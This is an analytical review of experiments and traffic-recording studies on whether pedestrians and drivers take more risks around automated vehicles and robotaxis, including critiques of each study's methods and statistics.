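The participants were 36 people recruited in Oldenburg, Germany, with an average age of 25. Each put on a virtual-reality headset and walked across a simulated street, 12 meters wide including the sidewalks, to deliver a pizza. Cars came from the left at 50 kilometers per hour in two waves, with a gap of about three seconds between the waves. The participant could step into the gap, in front of the first car of the second wave, or wait for all the cars to pass.

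That first car was sometimes automated and sometimes human-driven. The automated car always yielded as soon as the participant stepped onto the road, and showed a blue light as it slowed. A human driver stopped only if the participant made a hand gesture and pressed a button, and even then only half the time. The researchers explained the difference beforehand and let participants practice with both kinds of car.

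Participants earned one point for a delivery and two for a prompt delivery. In urgent trials, they could earn the second point only by crossing in front of a car. They expected to receive between 8 and 10 euros depending on their score, and the researchers told them that a fatal collision would end the game and cost them the extra money.

Şahin and colleagues analyzed the crossings in two ways. The first analysis compared the automated car with human drivers who had given no sign of whether they would stop. The second compared it with human drivers who could be persuaded to yield. Their statistical model gave these chances that a participant would cross in front of the car:

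| | Automated car | Human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver's response unknown | 73% | 26% |
| Human driver willing to yield | 71% | 72% |

When only the automated car was sure to stop, participants were nearly three times as likely to cross in front of it as in front of a human-driven car. When human drivers would yield too, the difference disappeared. Participants seem to have been taking advantage of the low risk rather than reacting to the absence of a driver. Millard-Ball's game predicts this, since its pedestrian cares only about delay and danger.

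The second comparison is weaker than the first. It covers 524 of the 860 trials, leaving out those in which a participant stepped out in front of a human driver without knowing whether the car would stop and those in which a participant waited for a driver programmed to ignore her. Participants' choices partly determined which trials remained, so the two groups may differ in other ways. With only 36 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

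The human drivers in the second comparison had agreed to stop, whereas participants stepped out in front of the automated car without any such agreement. The experiment never included a human driver who was certain to brake but had not agreed to. People might be reluctant, out of courtesy, to impose on that driver but not on a machine, and the experiment would not have detected this.

Şahin and colleagues wanted participants to behave like people who had lived with automated cars for years, so they told them that these cars always yield. Their result is therefore good evidence that people cross more boldly, at least in a game, when they recognize a car that reliably yields, but it gives no evidence that people on real streets will conclude on their own that automated cars always yield.

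### Police officers and other pedestrians

In some trials, a virtual police officer, a mother and child, or a pedestrian walking into the road appeared near the participant. In the first analysis, the chance of crossing fell from 38% when participants were alone to 16% when the officer was there. Crossing was not illegal in the game, and the officer intervened only half the time. When that happened, the participant earned nothing for that delivery. A mild and uncertain penalty was enough to change behavior, which supports Camara and Fox's search for alternatives to the threat of a collision.

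The officer reduced crossing by 36 percentage points in front of automated cars and by 12 points in front of human-driven ones. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that policing works better around automated cars. There was also less room for a reduction in front of human drivers, because few participants crossed in front of them to begin with.

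When another pedestrian walked into the road, participants were 33 percentage points more likely to cross. Şahin and colleagues caution that this pedestrian also stopped the traffic, so participants who followed took no risk. But the same would happen on a real street, where the first person to step in front of a robotaxi stops it for everyone behind her. The car may then have to wait for the whole group, even if only one of them was willing to step out first.

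Most other evidence on the influence of bystanders is similar. The Queensland University of Technology in Australia (QUT, 2024) reports research in which nearby pedestrians influenced crossing decisions around automated vehicles more than anything else did. But Şahin and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which a group of people crossing had no significant effect.

In the first analysis, the mother and child made almost no difference to the chance of crossing, which was 39%. Yet when asked afterward how they would act in real traffic, most participants said they would generally follow the rules in front of children. Either people are less considerate than they say, or a virtual child makes them feel less responsible than a real one would. In the second analysis, the mother and child reduced crossing in front of human drivers by 19 percentage points but left crossing in front of automated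 cars almost unchanged. This was the only significant difference of its kind among several the researchers tested, so it may be due to chance.

In the first analysis, participants crossed 49% of the time when the delivery was urgent and 35% when it was not. Urgency had about the same effect for both kinds of car. Commuters running for a train may therefore be bolder than the averages suggest around both robotaxis and human drivers.

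### Why some people hesitate

Automated cars that always yield do not necessarily make people cross more boldly. Şahin and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which 30 younger adults and 30 older ones, aged 68 to 81, walked across a simulated two-way street. The automated cars were easy to recognize and always stopped, while the conventional cars never braked. Even so, in some conditions participants were more hesitant to cross in front of the automated cars than the conventional ones. They seemed to rely mainly on how each vehicle was moving, whether or not it was automated.

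Şahin and colleagues describe another virtual-reality study, in which 180 participants waited longer before crossing when some or all of the cars were automated. They suggest that their own participants were bolder because they already knew that the automated cars would stop. If so, people may be cautious when they first see a robotaxi and become bolder later, or only after they have heard how the cars behave.

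A pedestrian who waits until a robotaxi has visibly slowed also spares its passengers a harsh stop. But one of Şahin and colleagues' participants said he crossed in front of automated cars without even waiting for the blue light.

People may also misjudge how much time they are giving the car. Ye and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which 60 people faced automated vehicles traveling at 25 to 35 miles per hour. Participants accepted gaps of fewer seconds when the vehicles were faster, probably because a faster car is farther away at any given number of seconds from arrival, so its image grows more slowly in the pedestrian's eye and it looks less threatening. For the passenger, the higher speed and the shorter gap both mean harder braking. A car at 25 miles per hour with a four-second gap has to decelerate at about 1.4 meters per second squared to stop in time. At 35 miles per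 hour with a three-second gap, it has to decelerate at 2.6.

### Driving style and trust

If boldness depends on trust, the way an automated car drives could encourage or discourage it. Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, had 30 people, 28 of them college students, walk on a treadmill while wearing a virtual-reality headset. The participants had to carry balls back and forth across a two-lane, one-way street, which meant crossing it six times in each condition. All the cars were automated and approached at 35 miles per hour, or 15.6 meters per second. They had one of three driving styles:

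| Driving style | Distance at which the car reacts | Maximum acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 50 m | 3 m/s² |
| Normal | 30 m | 5 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 10 m | 8 m/s² |

The defensive car slowed for a person waiting at the curb, while the aggressive one kept its speed until someone was in its lane. If the limits in the table also apply to braking, the aggressive car would need about 15 meters to stop from full speed, more than the distance at which it reacted. Jayaraman and colleagues state that the cars always stopped for a pedestrian on the street, but participants did not know they would.

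Participants trusted the cars less when they saw the driving as more aggressive, though a traffic signal at the crosswalk weakened this effect. When they trusted the cars more, they crossed closer to them and spent more time jaywalking, which the researchers defined as crossing outside the crosswalk or when the car had the right of way. A robotaxi that brakes early and gently might therefore encourage jaywalking that later forces it to brake hard.

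Other results from the same experiment fit this account less well. Participants who trusted the cars more also waited longer at the curb and took longer to finish the task. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that these participants felt less worried and hurried, so trust may have made them more patient. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because participants rated their trust after crossing. Crossing close to a car without being hit may have made them trust it more.

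### Crossing without danger

A virtual car can't injure anyone, and this could distort the results in either direction. Şahin and colleagues illustrate the theory with a game in which the pedestrian loses 1,000 units in a collision and one unit for a short delay. She should step out only if she is more than 99.8% sure that the car will yield. Their participants crossed in front of human drivers about a quarter of the time, though they were far less sure than that. A collision in the experiment could cost them only about two euros, and they rated the realism of the virtual street below the middle of the scale.

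If people are bolder around virtual human drivers than real ones, the experiment may understate how much reliable yielding would change their behavior. On a real street, fewer than 26% might step out in front of an unpredictable driver, which would leave more room for an increase. But people might not believe in a real robotaxi's reliability as readily as they believed the rules of a game.

Some theories of risk suggest that people will offset part of any gain in safety by taking more risks. Hulse, in *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, describes the idea that each person has a level of risk she is willing to accept. If automated cars bring the perceived risk below that level, she will take more chances to save time. Hulse notes that researchers dispute whether such theories are valid. The pizza-delivery experiment fits them, but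 it would also fit a simpler account in which people weigh advantages and disadvantages without aiming for any particular level of risk.

Some evidence suggests that people behave in virtual streets much as they do in real ones. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues, 2020) examined 540 virtual crossings by 30 people at a crosswalk without a signal. Participants accepted 508 gaps in traffic and rejected 1,195. The gaps they accepted and their walking speeds resembled published figures from real streets.

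But the virtual cars were automated, while the real ones had human drivers. If the lack of danger in the simulation made participants bolder and the lack of a driver made them more cautious, the two effects could have canceled out. Unlike pedestrians on a real street, participants also earned a bonus for finishing quickly and keeping a safe distance from the cars.

Another limitation is that the participants were young. Their average age was 25 in Şahin and colleagues' experiment and 22.5 in both of Jayaraman and colleagues' studies. Şahin and colleagues cite earlier findings that younger people are more receptive to automated vehicles. An older person who walks slowly has more to fear from a car that fails to stop and may stay cautious for longer.

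### Learning over repeated encounters

Few researchers have measured whether people become bolder as they gain experience with automated cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2020) tested whether experience changed people's crossing decisions, using a real automated car with a safety driver on a closed track. Participants stood at least 3 meters from the car's lane and signaled with their arms whether they would cross. Seventeen people completed two runs of six trials, and their decisions did not change significantly between the runs.

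This is weak evidence against learning. In half of the trials, the car drove past without stopping, so participants had no reason to conclude that it would always yield. Twelve approaches are also few compared with the hundreds a resident of central San Francisco might see.

A ride in the car seemed to matter more. The nine participants who had ridden around the track in it before the experiment were willing to take more risk than the ten who had not. Some of the nine also misread an amber light, which meant the car would not stop, as a sign that it had seen them and would yield. The statistical test appears to treat each trial as independent evidence, which makes the result look more certain than a sample of 19 people can justify. If the effect is real, robotaxi companies are making their passengers bolder pedestrians by giving them smooth rides.

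People also seem able to learn within a single session. In the study with 180 participants, some teenagers realized that the virtual cars reacted to them and began stepping back and forth in the road to play with them. Şahin and colleagues describe another experiment in which automated cars kept coming without yielding. After a few had passed, participants stepped out anyway to save time, relying on what they had heard about the cars' emergency brakes.

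No simulator study appears to have followed the same people for weeks to see whether they accept shorter gaps as they get used to cars that always yield. *Pedestrians perception of road crossing*, published in October 2025, used virtual reality to examine whether people adapted with repeated exposure, but its main findings are about other things, such as a greater sense of danger when the automated vehicle was coming downhill. In *Pedestrian profiling based on road crossing decisions*, Shahi, Debnath and colleagues asked 281 people about their intentions and warn that exposure over time may change how people behave.

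The closest thing to such a study took place outdoors. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, asked 33 people to cross a road in a Chinese robotaxi zone as many times as they safely could in 20 minutes. Trust in the cars rose afterward, and it was higher among people who reported more careless habits, such as crossing without checking for traffic. Chang and colleagues suggest the cars' safe responses to such mistakes may have strengthened these people's trust. They did not report whether anyone began to leave the cars less room.

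## Experiments with real vehicles

Unlike a virtual vehicle, a real one can hurt people, so researchers must first make sure that it won't. In most of their experiments, people have crossed in front of a seemingly driverless vehicle much as they would in front of any other, though some have felt less safe. A few people have crossed more boldly when they knew that someone would stop the vehicle in time.

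### A vehicle that competes for the crossing

In most such experiments, the vehicle always yields to someone about to cross its path. In a trial reported in April 2026, Soni and Fox tested an automated vehicle that sometimes did not yield. Each of 27 volunteers crossed 20 times in front of the vehicle, which was controlled by Sequential Chicken, the model in which both sides repeatedly choose between going fast and going slow.

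The vehicle was a converted mobility scooter with a hard canopy and room for one passenger. *OpenPodcar2* (Soni, Waltham and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can reach 15 kilometers per hour, but for the trial its software held it to 0.2 meters per second, about a seventh of walking speed. Participants walking at a normal pace could have passed before it came near them, so Soni and Fox told them to put one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them to roughly 0.4 meters per second.

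Every half second, the software checked whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to collide. If they were, it chose between full speed and half speed at random, using the model's probabilities for that position. Soni and Fox set the penalty for a collision at 100 seconds of lost time.

Ordinary obstacle avoidance would have stopped the vehicle every time, so the researchers erased pedestrians from the images that those safety systems use. The only remaining safeguard against a collision was a passenger holding a switch, who could cut the power at once by letting go. The researchers told participants about this passenger in printed instructions and explained that if the passenger had to abort a crossing, the participant would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

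The passenger also changed the vehicle's starting point between crossings, moving it closer if the pedestrian had gone first and farther away if the vehicle had, which kept the encounters evenly matched. Out of 5,773 recorded moments, Soni and Fox found 572 in which the pedestrian and the vehicle were competing for the same space. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. Moving the starting point pushes both shares toward 50%, so they don't reliably show how often each would go first on a street.

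Where pedestrians yielded is more informative. At 4 meters from the meeting point, almost nobody had yielded. As pedestrians came closer, the share who had yielded rose along an S-shaped curve until it included nearly everyone to whom the vehicle had not already yielded. Sequential Chicken predicts this shape, but it also predicts that pedestrians yield only about half the time in the last meter. Real pedestrians almost always yielded there, though few encounters got that far.

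Soni and Fox did not test a vehicle that always yielded. Their trial therefore shows that people give way to a vehicle that might not stop, but it can't show that they do so because the vehicle sometimes doesn't yield. Soni and Fox also did not report whether participants were bolder on their twentieth crossing than on their first, and the shifting starting point would have made such a trend hard to detect.

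### What a three-second collision could mean

A collision cost of 3 seconds best fits participants' behavior. Taken literally, this means they would have let the vehicle hit them to save slightly more than 3 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a value in the millions of seconds in real traffic, and they discuss several reasons for the low figure.

One possible explanation is that participants trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle. Another is that a vehicle moving at 0.2 meters per second would be unlikely to hurt them even if it touched them. They may also have been avoiding closeness rather than impact. In the model, a collision occurs whenever the pedestrian and the vehicle are both in the last two boxes before the meeting point. Each of the pedestrian's boxes was 20 centimeters long, so someone could "collide" with the vehicle without touching it, while standing up to 40 centimeters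 from the meeting point. Camara and Fox cite a standard figure of 45 centimeters for the intimate zone around a person, where a stranger's presence is usually uncomfortable. It may be reasonable to give up three seconds to keep a vehicle out of that zone.

Earlier experiments that Camara and Fox review help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. In one, pairs of people walking toward and past each other in a laboratory also behaved as if a collision were as bad as losing about 3 seconds. No vehicle was involved, so a low value can occur without trust in someone holding a stop switch. In virtual reality, however, participants avoided a simulated car as if a collision were as bad as losing an almost infinite amount of time. A virtual car is even less able to injure anyone than a slow scooter, which suggests that people respond to how threatening a vehicle seems as well as to the harm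 it could do.

The 3-second figure also depends on an assumption that did not hold in the trial, so it describes the shape of the yielding curve better than it measures how much people mind being hit. The model assumes that both sides lose equally from a collision, but the vehicle behaved as if it would lose 100 seconds. Someone who would lose only 3 seconds does best against such a vehicle by never slowing down, because the vehicle will usually slow first. Yet participants immediately chose to go slow in 26% of the contested moments. Either they had not worked out how readily the vehicle gave way, or they disliked a close encounter more than the figure implies.

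### Testing the person with the switch

Three participants kept going until the passenger had to make an emergency stop. The vehicle didn't hit anyone. All three said afterward that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would not have behaved so aggressively if no one had been there to stop the vehicle.

A pedestrian facing a robotaxi is in a similar position if she is confident its software will stop it. The three participants acted more boldly because they knew about a safeguard, as the predicted feedback loop requires. But the other 24 never forced a stop, although they had read the same instructions and had 20 chances each. Most people may not force a vehicle to stop even when they know it won't be allowed to hit them, at least in a session of 20 to 40 minutes.

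The game models do not account for what the three volunteers gained by forcing a stop. An aborted crossing counted as a failure, so forcing a stop saved them no time. They may have been curious, or bored after walking tile by tile past a very slow scooter. People may also feel freer to test the rules in an experiment than on a street.

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes provoke cars that appear to be driverless. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) describes "griefing", a gamer's term for harassing other players, during on-road studies of a car with a hidden driver. The behavior ranged from playful to aggressive. If some people obstruct robotaxis for amusement, shorter waits at crosswalks will do little to discourage them.

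### Crossing in front of an empty seat

The best-known hidden-driver experiment took place at Stanford University in early 2015. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat and added fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" to an electric Volkswagen. A colleague told the driver by radio when to set off so that the car would reach a crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. The researchers filmed 49 people there and another 18 at a traffic circle popular with cyclists.

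The disguise worked on most of the 30 people interviewed, of whom 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Only two of the 67 people filmed clearly avoided passing in front of the car, both on the second day, when the driver approached faster, braked later and briefly moved forward again after stopping. Others hesitated when the car crept forward, but most still crossed. One person annoyed by the car said that a human driver would have provoked a much more negative reaction.

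These results show that people can recognize a car as driverless and still walk in front of it, but not that people become bolder. Pedestrians had the right of way at the crosswalk, so they had no need to jaywalk or take a risk. Rothenbücher and colleagues also didn't film the same car with a visible driver, and they relied on the paths pedestrians walked to judge that they crossed normally.

They argue that pedestrians look at drivers to check that the driver has seen them and to pressure the driver to stop. Pressure is unnecessary if software follows fixed rules, and as they put it, "We do not need to give robots 'the look.'" Pedestrians still need to know they have been seen, and this seems to have made people uneasy in an experiment in a parking garage in Gothenburg, Sweden.

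Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018) used a right-hand-drive Volvo for the experiment in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*. They hid the real steering wheel and put a dummy one on the left, where Swedish pedestrians expect to see the driver. The person behind the dummy wheel either watched the road and made eye contact or read a newspaper, as if the car were driving itself. The car either approached at about 12 kilometers per hour and stopped about 3 meters short of where participants crossed, or was already stopped there. In some encounters, a strip of lights on the windshield showed when the car was about to yield, and participants had learned what the lights meant.

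Twenty-four people rated how safe they felt, from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The median ratings were:

| | Car approaching | Car standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently human-driven | 5 | 5 |
| Apparently automated, no external display | 3 | 4 |
| Apparently automated, with external display | 5 | 5 |

This unease might at first keep pedestrians from exploiting robotaxis. One participant reported waiting until the car had completely stopped, and people who do that don't cause abrupt stops. An external display could remove some of this caution. In a smaller experiment by the same team, nine people stood at the roadside and said whether they would start crossing before the car had stopped. One said yes without the display and three with it. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result agrees with the French survey by Bonneviot and colleagues.

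The supposedly automated car still had someone in the apparent driver's seat, and a person reading a newspaper there may be more unsettling than an empty seat. In some encounters, Habibovic and colleagues had the car drive past before the participant reached the road, partly to keep participants from coming to feel that it always stopped. This made the ratings easier to compare, but it also discouraged the learning that the feedback loop depends on.

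People's comfort may also be a poor predictor of how much room they leave. In another hidden-driver experiment, Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, measured the critical gap, roughly the smallest gap in which a person is willing to cross. This gap did not change significantly when the car carried a "self-driving" sign or the apparent driver read a newspaper, although participants said in interviews that they had taken these things into account.

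Pedestrians' behavior may also depend on whether they really have to cross. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) contrasts the Stanford results with those of an earlier dummy-wheel experiment, in which many people said they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle because they could not confirm that it had seen them. The people at Stanford were on their way somewhere, and someone late for class may cross without the reassurance she would ask for in an interview.

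### How much people differ

A small group of very bold pedestrians can go unnoticed in an average. Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, found wide differences among ten people at a university in Linz, Austria. Some consistently stopped for the vehicle, while others ignored its path even when it warned them.

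The vehicle was a small remote-controlled robot that followed a fixed line, like a tram in a pedestrian zone. Participants walked back and forth across the line while answering trivia questions on a phone, sometimes with headphones on. In some encounters, the robot sounded an alarm, the phone displayed a warning, or both. Of the 224 encounters, 187 had complete tracking data.

Participants went first in 164 of the 184 encounters that the researchers classified and waited in the other 20. They stopped in 3% of encounters without a warning and 18% with one. (These percentages leave out encounters in which headphones may have drowned out the robot's alarm.)

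Such differences matter for a vehicle that always yields, because its progress depends on the boldest people at the crossing. If 20 people a minute reach a crosswalk and one in ten steps out regardless of traffic, the vehicle has to yield to two people every minute, even when the other 18 would let it pass.

But a person who ignores a robot while answering trivia questions may be distracted rather than bold. Most participants who went first also left plenty of room. When they cleared the robot's path, it was on average about three seconds away without a warning and 3.4 seconds away with one, a difference that was not statistically significant overall. The researchers excluded three encounters in which pedestrians or other obstacles had forced the robot to stop. That made sense for measuring how close people came to a moving vehicle, but it left out the forced stops central to the feedback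 loop.

### Why safe experiments leave out the danger

Del Re and colleagues note that using a car instead of a small robot would have raised significant safety concerns. Other teams have used slow-moving cars. In a Japanese experiment with a hidden driver, *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), researchers closed a stadium parking lot to the public and limited the car to 8 kilometers per hour. The internal reviewers of the Gothenburg experiments were satisfied partly because participants faced no more risk than in everyday traffic and crossed only when they felt safe. Some researchers remove the risk altogether by keeping the pedestrian out of the vehicle's path. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which reports an experiment at a real crosswalk, criticizes an earlier study for doing this.

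Low speeds also prevent the abrupt stops that the feedback loop predicts. The braking formula given earlier shows how hard each vehicle would have to brake for someone who steps out one second ahead of it:

| Setting | Speed | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Soni and Fox's trial | 0.7 km/h | 0.1 m/s² |
| Japanese parking lot | 8 km/h | 1.1 m/s² |
| Gothenburg garage | 12 km/h | 1.7 m/s² |
| City street | 40 km/h | 5.6 m/s² |

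Even a reckless crossing in these experiments would require only gentle braking.

The lack of danger makes it especially hard to test whether people cross more boldly. A full test of the theory would compare cars that are sure to stop with cars that might run someone over, but researchers can't ethically expose people to that risk. Instead, they compare two safe vehicles, one of which appears to have no driver. If danger is what affects how people cross real streets, such an experiment could find no difference even if the theory is right. The unchanged critical gap in Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues' experiment is therefore only weak evidence against the theory.

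Telling participants how a test vehicle is controlled can also show them how safe they are. Soni and Fox wanted participants to understand what the vehicle was doing, so the instructions described a passenger who would intervene, and three people then tested whether the passenger would. Rothenbücher and colleagues, with approval from Stanford's research compliance office, kept their driver secret until after people had crossed. Researchers still use hidden drivers. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) identifies disguising the driver as a car seat as the most common way to imitate a driverless car, and Large, Harvey and colleagues used a hidden driver in *On face value* (2025) to study a car with humanlike displays.

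Hiding the driver makes people's reactions more natural, but the driver must still avoid hitting them. These experiments also produce few encounters. The Stanford team, for example, ran its car for only three hours a day on three days. In cities with robotaxis, people on ordinary streets meet both automated vehicles and human drivers who might not stop, and researchers can record how people cross without adding to the danger.

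## What recorded traffic shows about people around automated vehicles

Automated vehicles track everyone near them, so they record in detail how people behave around them. Researchers have searched such recordings for differences in how people treat automated vehicles and ordinary cars. They have not found that pedestrians cross more boldly in front of automated vehicles, and one comparison of near-collisions suggests they cross less boldly. Drivers do seem to leave Waymo's cars less room when changing lanes, though that evidence also has weaknesses.

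### How one recording allows a comparison

A typical dataset gives the position of every car, cyclist and pedestrian several times a second, including the car that carries the sensors. Researchers can therefore compare moments when someone crossed that car's path with moments when someone crossed the path of an ordinary car nearby.

These recordings can't show whether pedestrians change their behavior as they gain experience with automated vehicles. In the two largest datasets discussed here, each clip lasts about ten seconds, and nothing connects a pedestrian in one clip with the same pedestrian a month later. The papers that introduced the three datasets date from 2020, 2021 and 2023, when most people had little or no experience of robotaxis, so someone who stepped out in front of one of these cars was probably reacting to an unfamiliar vehicle.

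### Pedestrians in near-collisions

In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how pedestrians avoid being hit, using Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 clips from six American cities. They classified the test vehicle that recorded each clip as automated and every other vehicle as human-driven. Pedestrians may have recognized the test vehicle as automated because it has conspicuous sensors on its roof, but the label does not establish that software was driving at the time.

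To find near-collisions, Pu and colleagues first kept pairs of pedestrians and vehicles whose paths came within 10 centimeters of each other, even if the two reached that spot at different times. They then projected both paths forward from each moment, allowing for turns, and estimated how long the vehicle would take to reach the point of collision. An encounter qualified if that time stayed below five seconds for at least one second. This left 411 encounters with the test vehicle and 2,404 with human-driven vehicles.

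In these recordings, pedestrians averaged 1.08 meters per second near the test vehicle and 1.28 near human-driven vehicles. Pu and colleagues interpret the slower pace as caution. It could equally be confidence, since someone who expects a car to wait has no reason to hurry.

Pu and colleagues' figures on yielding come from simulated pedestrians. They used reinforcement learning to train one on the recorded encounters with the automated test vehicle and another on those with human-driven vehicles. The training rewarded each for matching the recorded walking speeds and reaching its destination, and heavily penalized collisions. They then placed the simulated pedestrians among vehicles that repeated their recorded movements, and collected 29,934 dangerous encounters of each kind. The simulated pedestrians yielded in 46% of avoidance events with the automated vehicle and 37% of those with human-driven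 vehicles.

If people exploit automated cars, the first figure should be lower than the second. But the simulation is a poor test of that prediction, because the vehicles could not respond to the simulated pedestrians. A vehicle counted as yielding if it braked firmly or lost at least 35% of its speed while the pedestrian kept going, even if the real vehicle had slowed for a red light.

The percentages also imply that the automated car yielded less often than human drivers did, in 54% of events compared with 63%, so the data can't show how people behave around a car that always yields.

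Pu and colleagues also divided the encounters by speed, with the line at 1.9 meters per second for pedestrians and 3.5 for vehicles. They give results for both kinds of vehicle in two of the four resulting groups. The pedestrian yielded in the following share of events:

| | Automated car | Human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pedestrian, slow vehicle | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Slow pedestrian, fast vehicle | 73.6% | 77.5% |
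| All events | 46.1% | 37.2% |

Pedestrians yielded more often to the automated car overall, but slightly less often in both groups. A different mix of speeds could in principle explain this, but the mix the paper describes makes it harder to explain. According to Pu and colleagues, most encounters with the automated car paired a fast pedestrian with a slow car. If so, for the overall rate to reach 46%, pedestrians must have yielded in about 90% of the remaining encounters, more often than they did even when they were slow and the car was fast.

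Another check gives equally uneven results. Pu and colleagues swapped the two simulated pedestrians, so that each encountered the type of vehicle it had not been trained on. The one trained on the automated car averaged 1.20 meters per second among human-driven vehicles, close to the 1.28 of the real pedestrians there. The one trained on human-driven vehicles averaged 2.17 near the automated car, which is twice the speed of the real pedestrians there and closer to a jog than a walk. The first result suggests that the type of vehicle hardly matters. The second suggests a very large effect, but that simulated pedestrian was probably coping badly with situations unlike those in its training.

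Even a flawless version of this comparison could not show whether people step out in front of automated cars more readily, because Pu and colleagues examined only what people do once a collision is already close. They did not report how many pedestrians waited at the curb or how often an ordinary crossing turned into a near-collision. The sample may also leave out the early yielding that is supposed to make people bolder, because a car that slows early may never come within five seconds of hitting a pedestrian.

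### Crossing mid-block

Jaywalkers often cross in the middle of a block. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) examines such crossings in nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. Al-Haideri and Farooq divided the movements of 137 adults who crossed in front of the recording car into 1,875 one-second steps. For each step, a statistical model predicted whether the person would speed up or slow down.

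Judging by the model, people tended to speed up when the car was ahead of them and growing quickly in their field of view, perhaps to get out of its way. They tended to slow down when the danger came from behind. People who were still far from the other side were also more likely to speed up. This looks like ordinary self-protection, since a pedestrian who was sure the car would stop would have little reason to rush.

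However, the model was right only 58% of the time, and always guessing "slow down" would have been right 52% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that Al-Haideri and Farooq drew the line between the two choices almost exactly at an unchanged speed, so small measurement errors could make a person walking steadily count as speeding up or slowing down.

The study also had no comparison group of people crossing in front of human-driven cars, and it included only people who completed a crossing. It therefore provides some evidence about how people move once they are in the road, but not about whether an automated car makes them more willing to enter it.

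### Drivers who cut in front of Waymo cars

The recorded evidence that best fits the prediction concerns drivers. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 clips released by Waymo for cars that moved into the lane just ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cases with the Waymo behind and 3,172 with a human-driven vehicle behind. They measured the gap from the back of the car moving in to the front of the vehicle behind, as the first car entered the lane.

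| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car moving in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median amount by which it was faster than the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The typical driver left the Waymo 2 meters less room than it left the human-driven vehicle, at a higher speed. The difference is proportionally larger in time. Subtracting the last row from the one above it suggests that the Waymo was going about 45 kilometers per hour and the human-driven vehicle about 34. At those speeds, the Waymo would cover its gap in about 0.6 seconds and the human-driven vehicle in about 1.0.

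To check whether speed alone explained the result, Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases in which the following vehicle was traveling at 40 to 65 kilometers per hour. The median gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 meters, so most of the difference remained. They suggest that some drivers are deliberately exploiting the Waymo's caution, while others may have come to expect it to brake reliably.

However, the tightest gaps, those under 5 meters, were about a third rarer, when bullying should have made them more common too. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's dependable braking keeps such gaps from lasting. Alternatively, the Waymo may leave so much space ahead that drivers rarely need to squeeze in. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate any effect of this larger following distance from drivers' intentions.

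The drivers who moved in ahead of a Waymo were also pulling away from it faster, and a driver who is pulling away needs less room. If both vehicles kept their speed for two seconds, the 7.58-meter gap ahead of a Waymo would grow to about 11.4 meters and the 9.57-meter gap ahead of a human-driven vehicle to about 11.7, so the difference would almost disappear. The check on speed did not rule out that this explains the smaller gaps, because it matched the speed of the vehicle behind but not the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

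The measurements also appear to contain an error. Alhuraish and colleagues report the minimum distance between the two vehicles during the lane change, with medians of 12.10 meters for the Waymo and 13.21 meters for human-driven vehicles. They define the lane change as starting when they measure the gap, so the minimum can't be larger than that gap, yet both medians are several meters larger. In the paper's own worked example, the gap shrinks from 7.6 meters at entry to 5.0 meters by the end of the maneuver, as expected when a car brakes after moving in.

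One possible cause is that one distance is measured from bumper to bumper and the other between the vehicles' centers, which would make the second roughly a car's length longer. This wouldn't affect the finding if the gaps were correct. But the whole finding rests on a difference of 2 meters, less than half the length of a car, so the software could have produced it by treating the length of the Waymo and of other vehicles inconsistently.

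The median lane change in the data is also suspiciously short. It lasted 0.6 seconds, just above the half-second minimum for inclusion, while the worked example took 2.5 seconds. Some of the recorded lane changes may be cars that drifted within their lane or only appeared to change lanes because the road curved.

Even if drivers leave a Waymo less room, pedestrians may not take more risks around it. For a driver at low speed, a collision usually means repairs and an argument over insurance. If that is as bad as losing 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours), then by the stepping-out rule above, a driver who would save 10 seconds can accept a one-in-10,000 chance that the other car won't yield. The pedestrian in the earlier example could accept only a one-in-a-million chance. Drivers should therefore exploit a cautious car first, and pedestrians might do so much later or not at all.

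Alhuraish and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of Waymo recordings in which human drivers followed automated cars more closely than they followed other cars. This is hard to explain as exploitation, because a driver gains little by tailgating a car that may stop abruptly. Drivers may find Waymo cars' movements easier to predict, which could also explain some of the shorter gaps.

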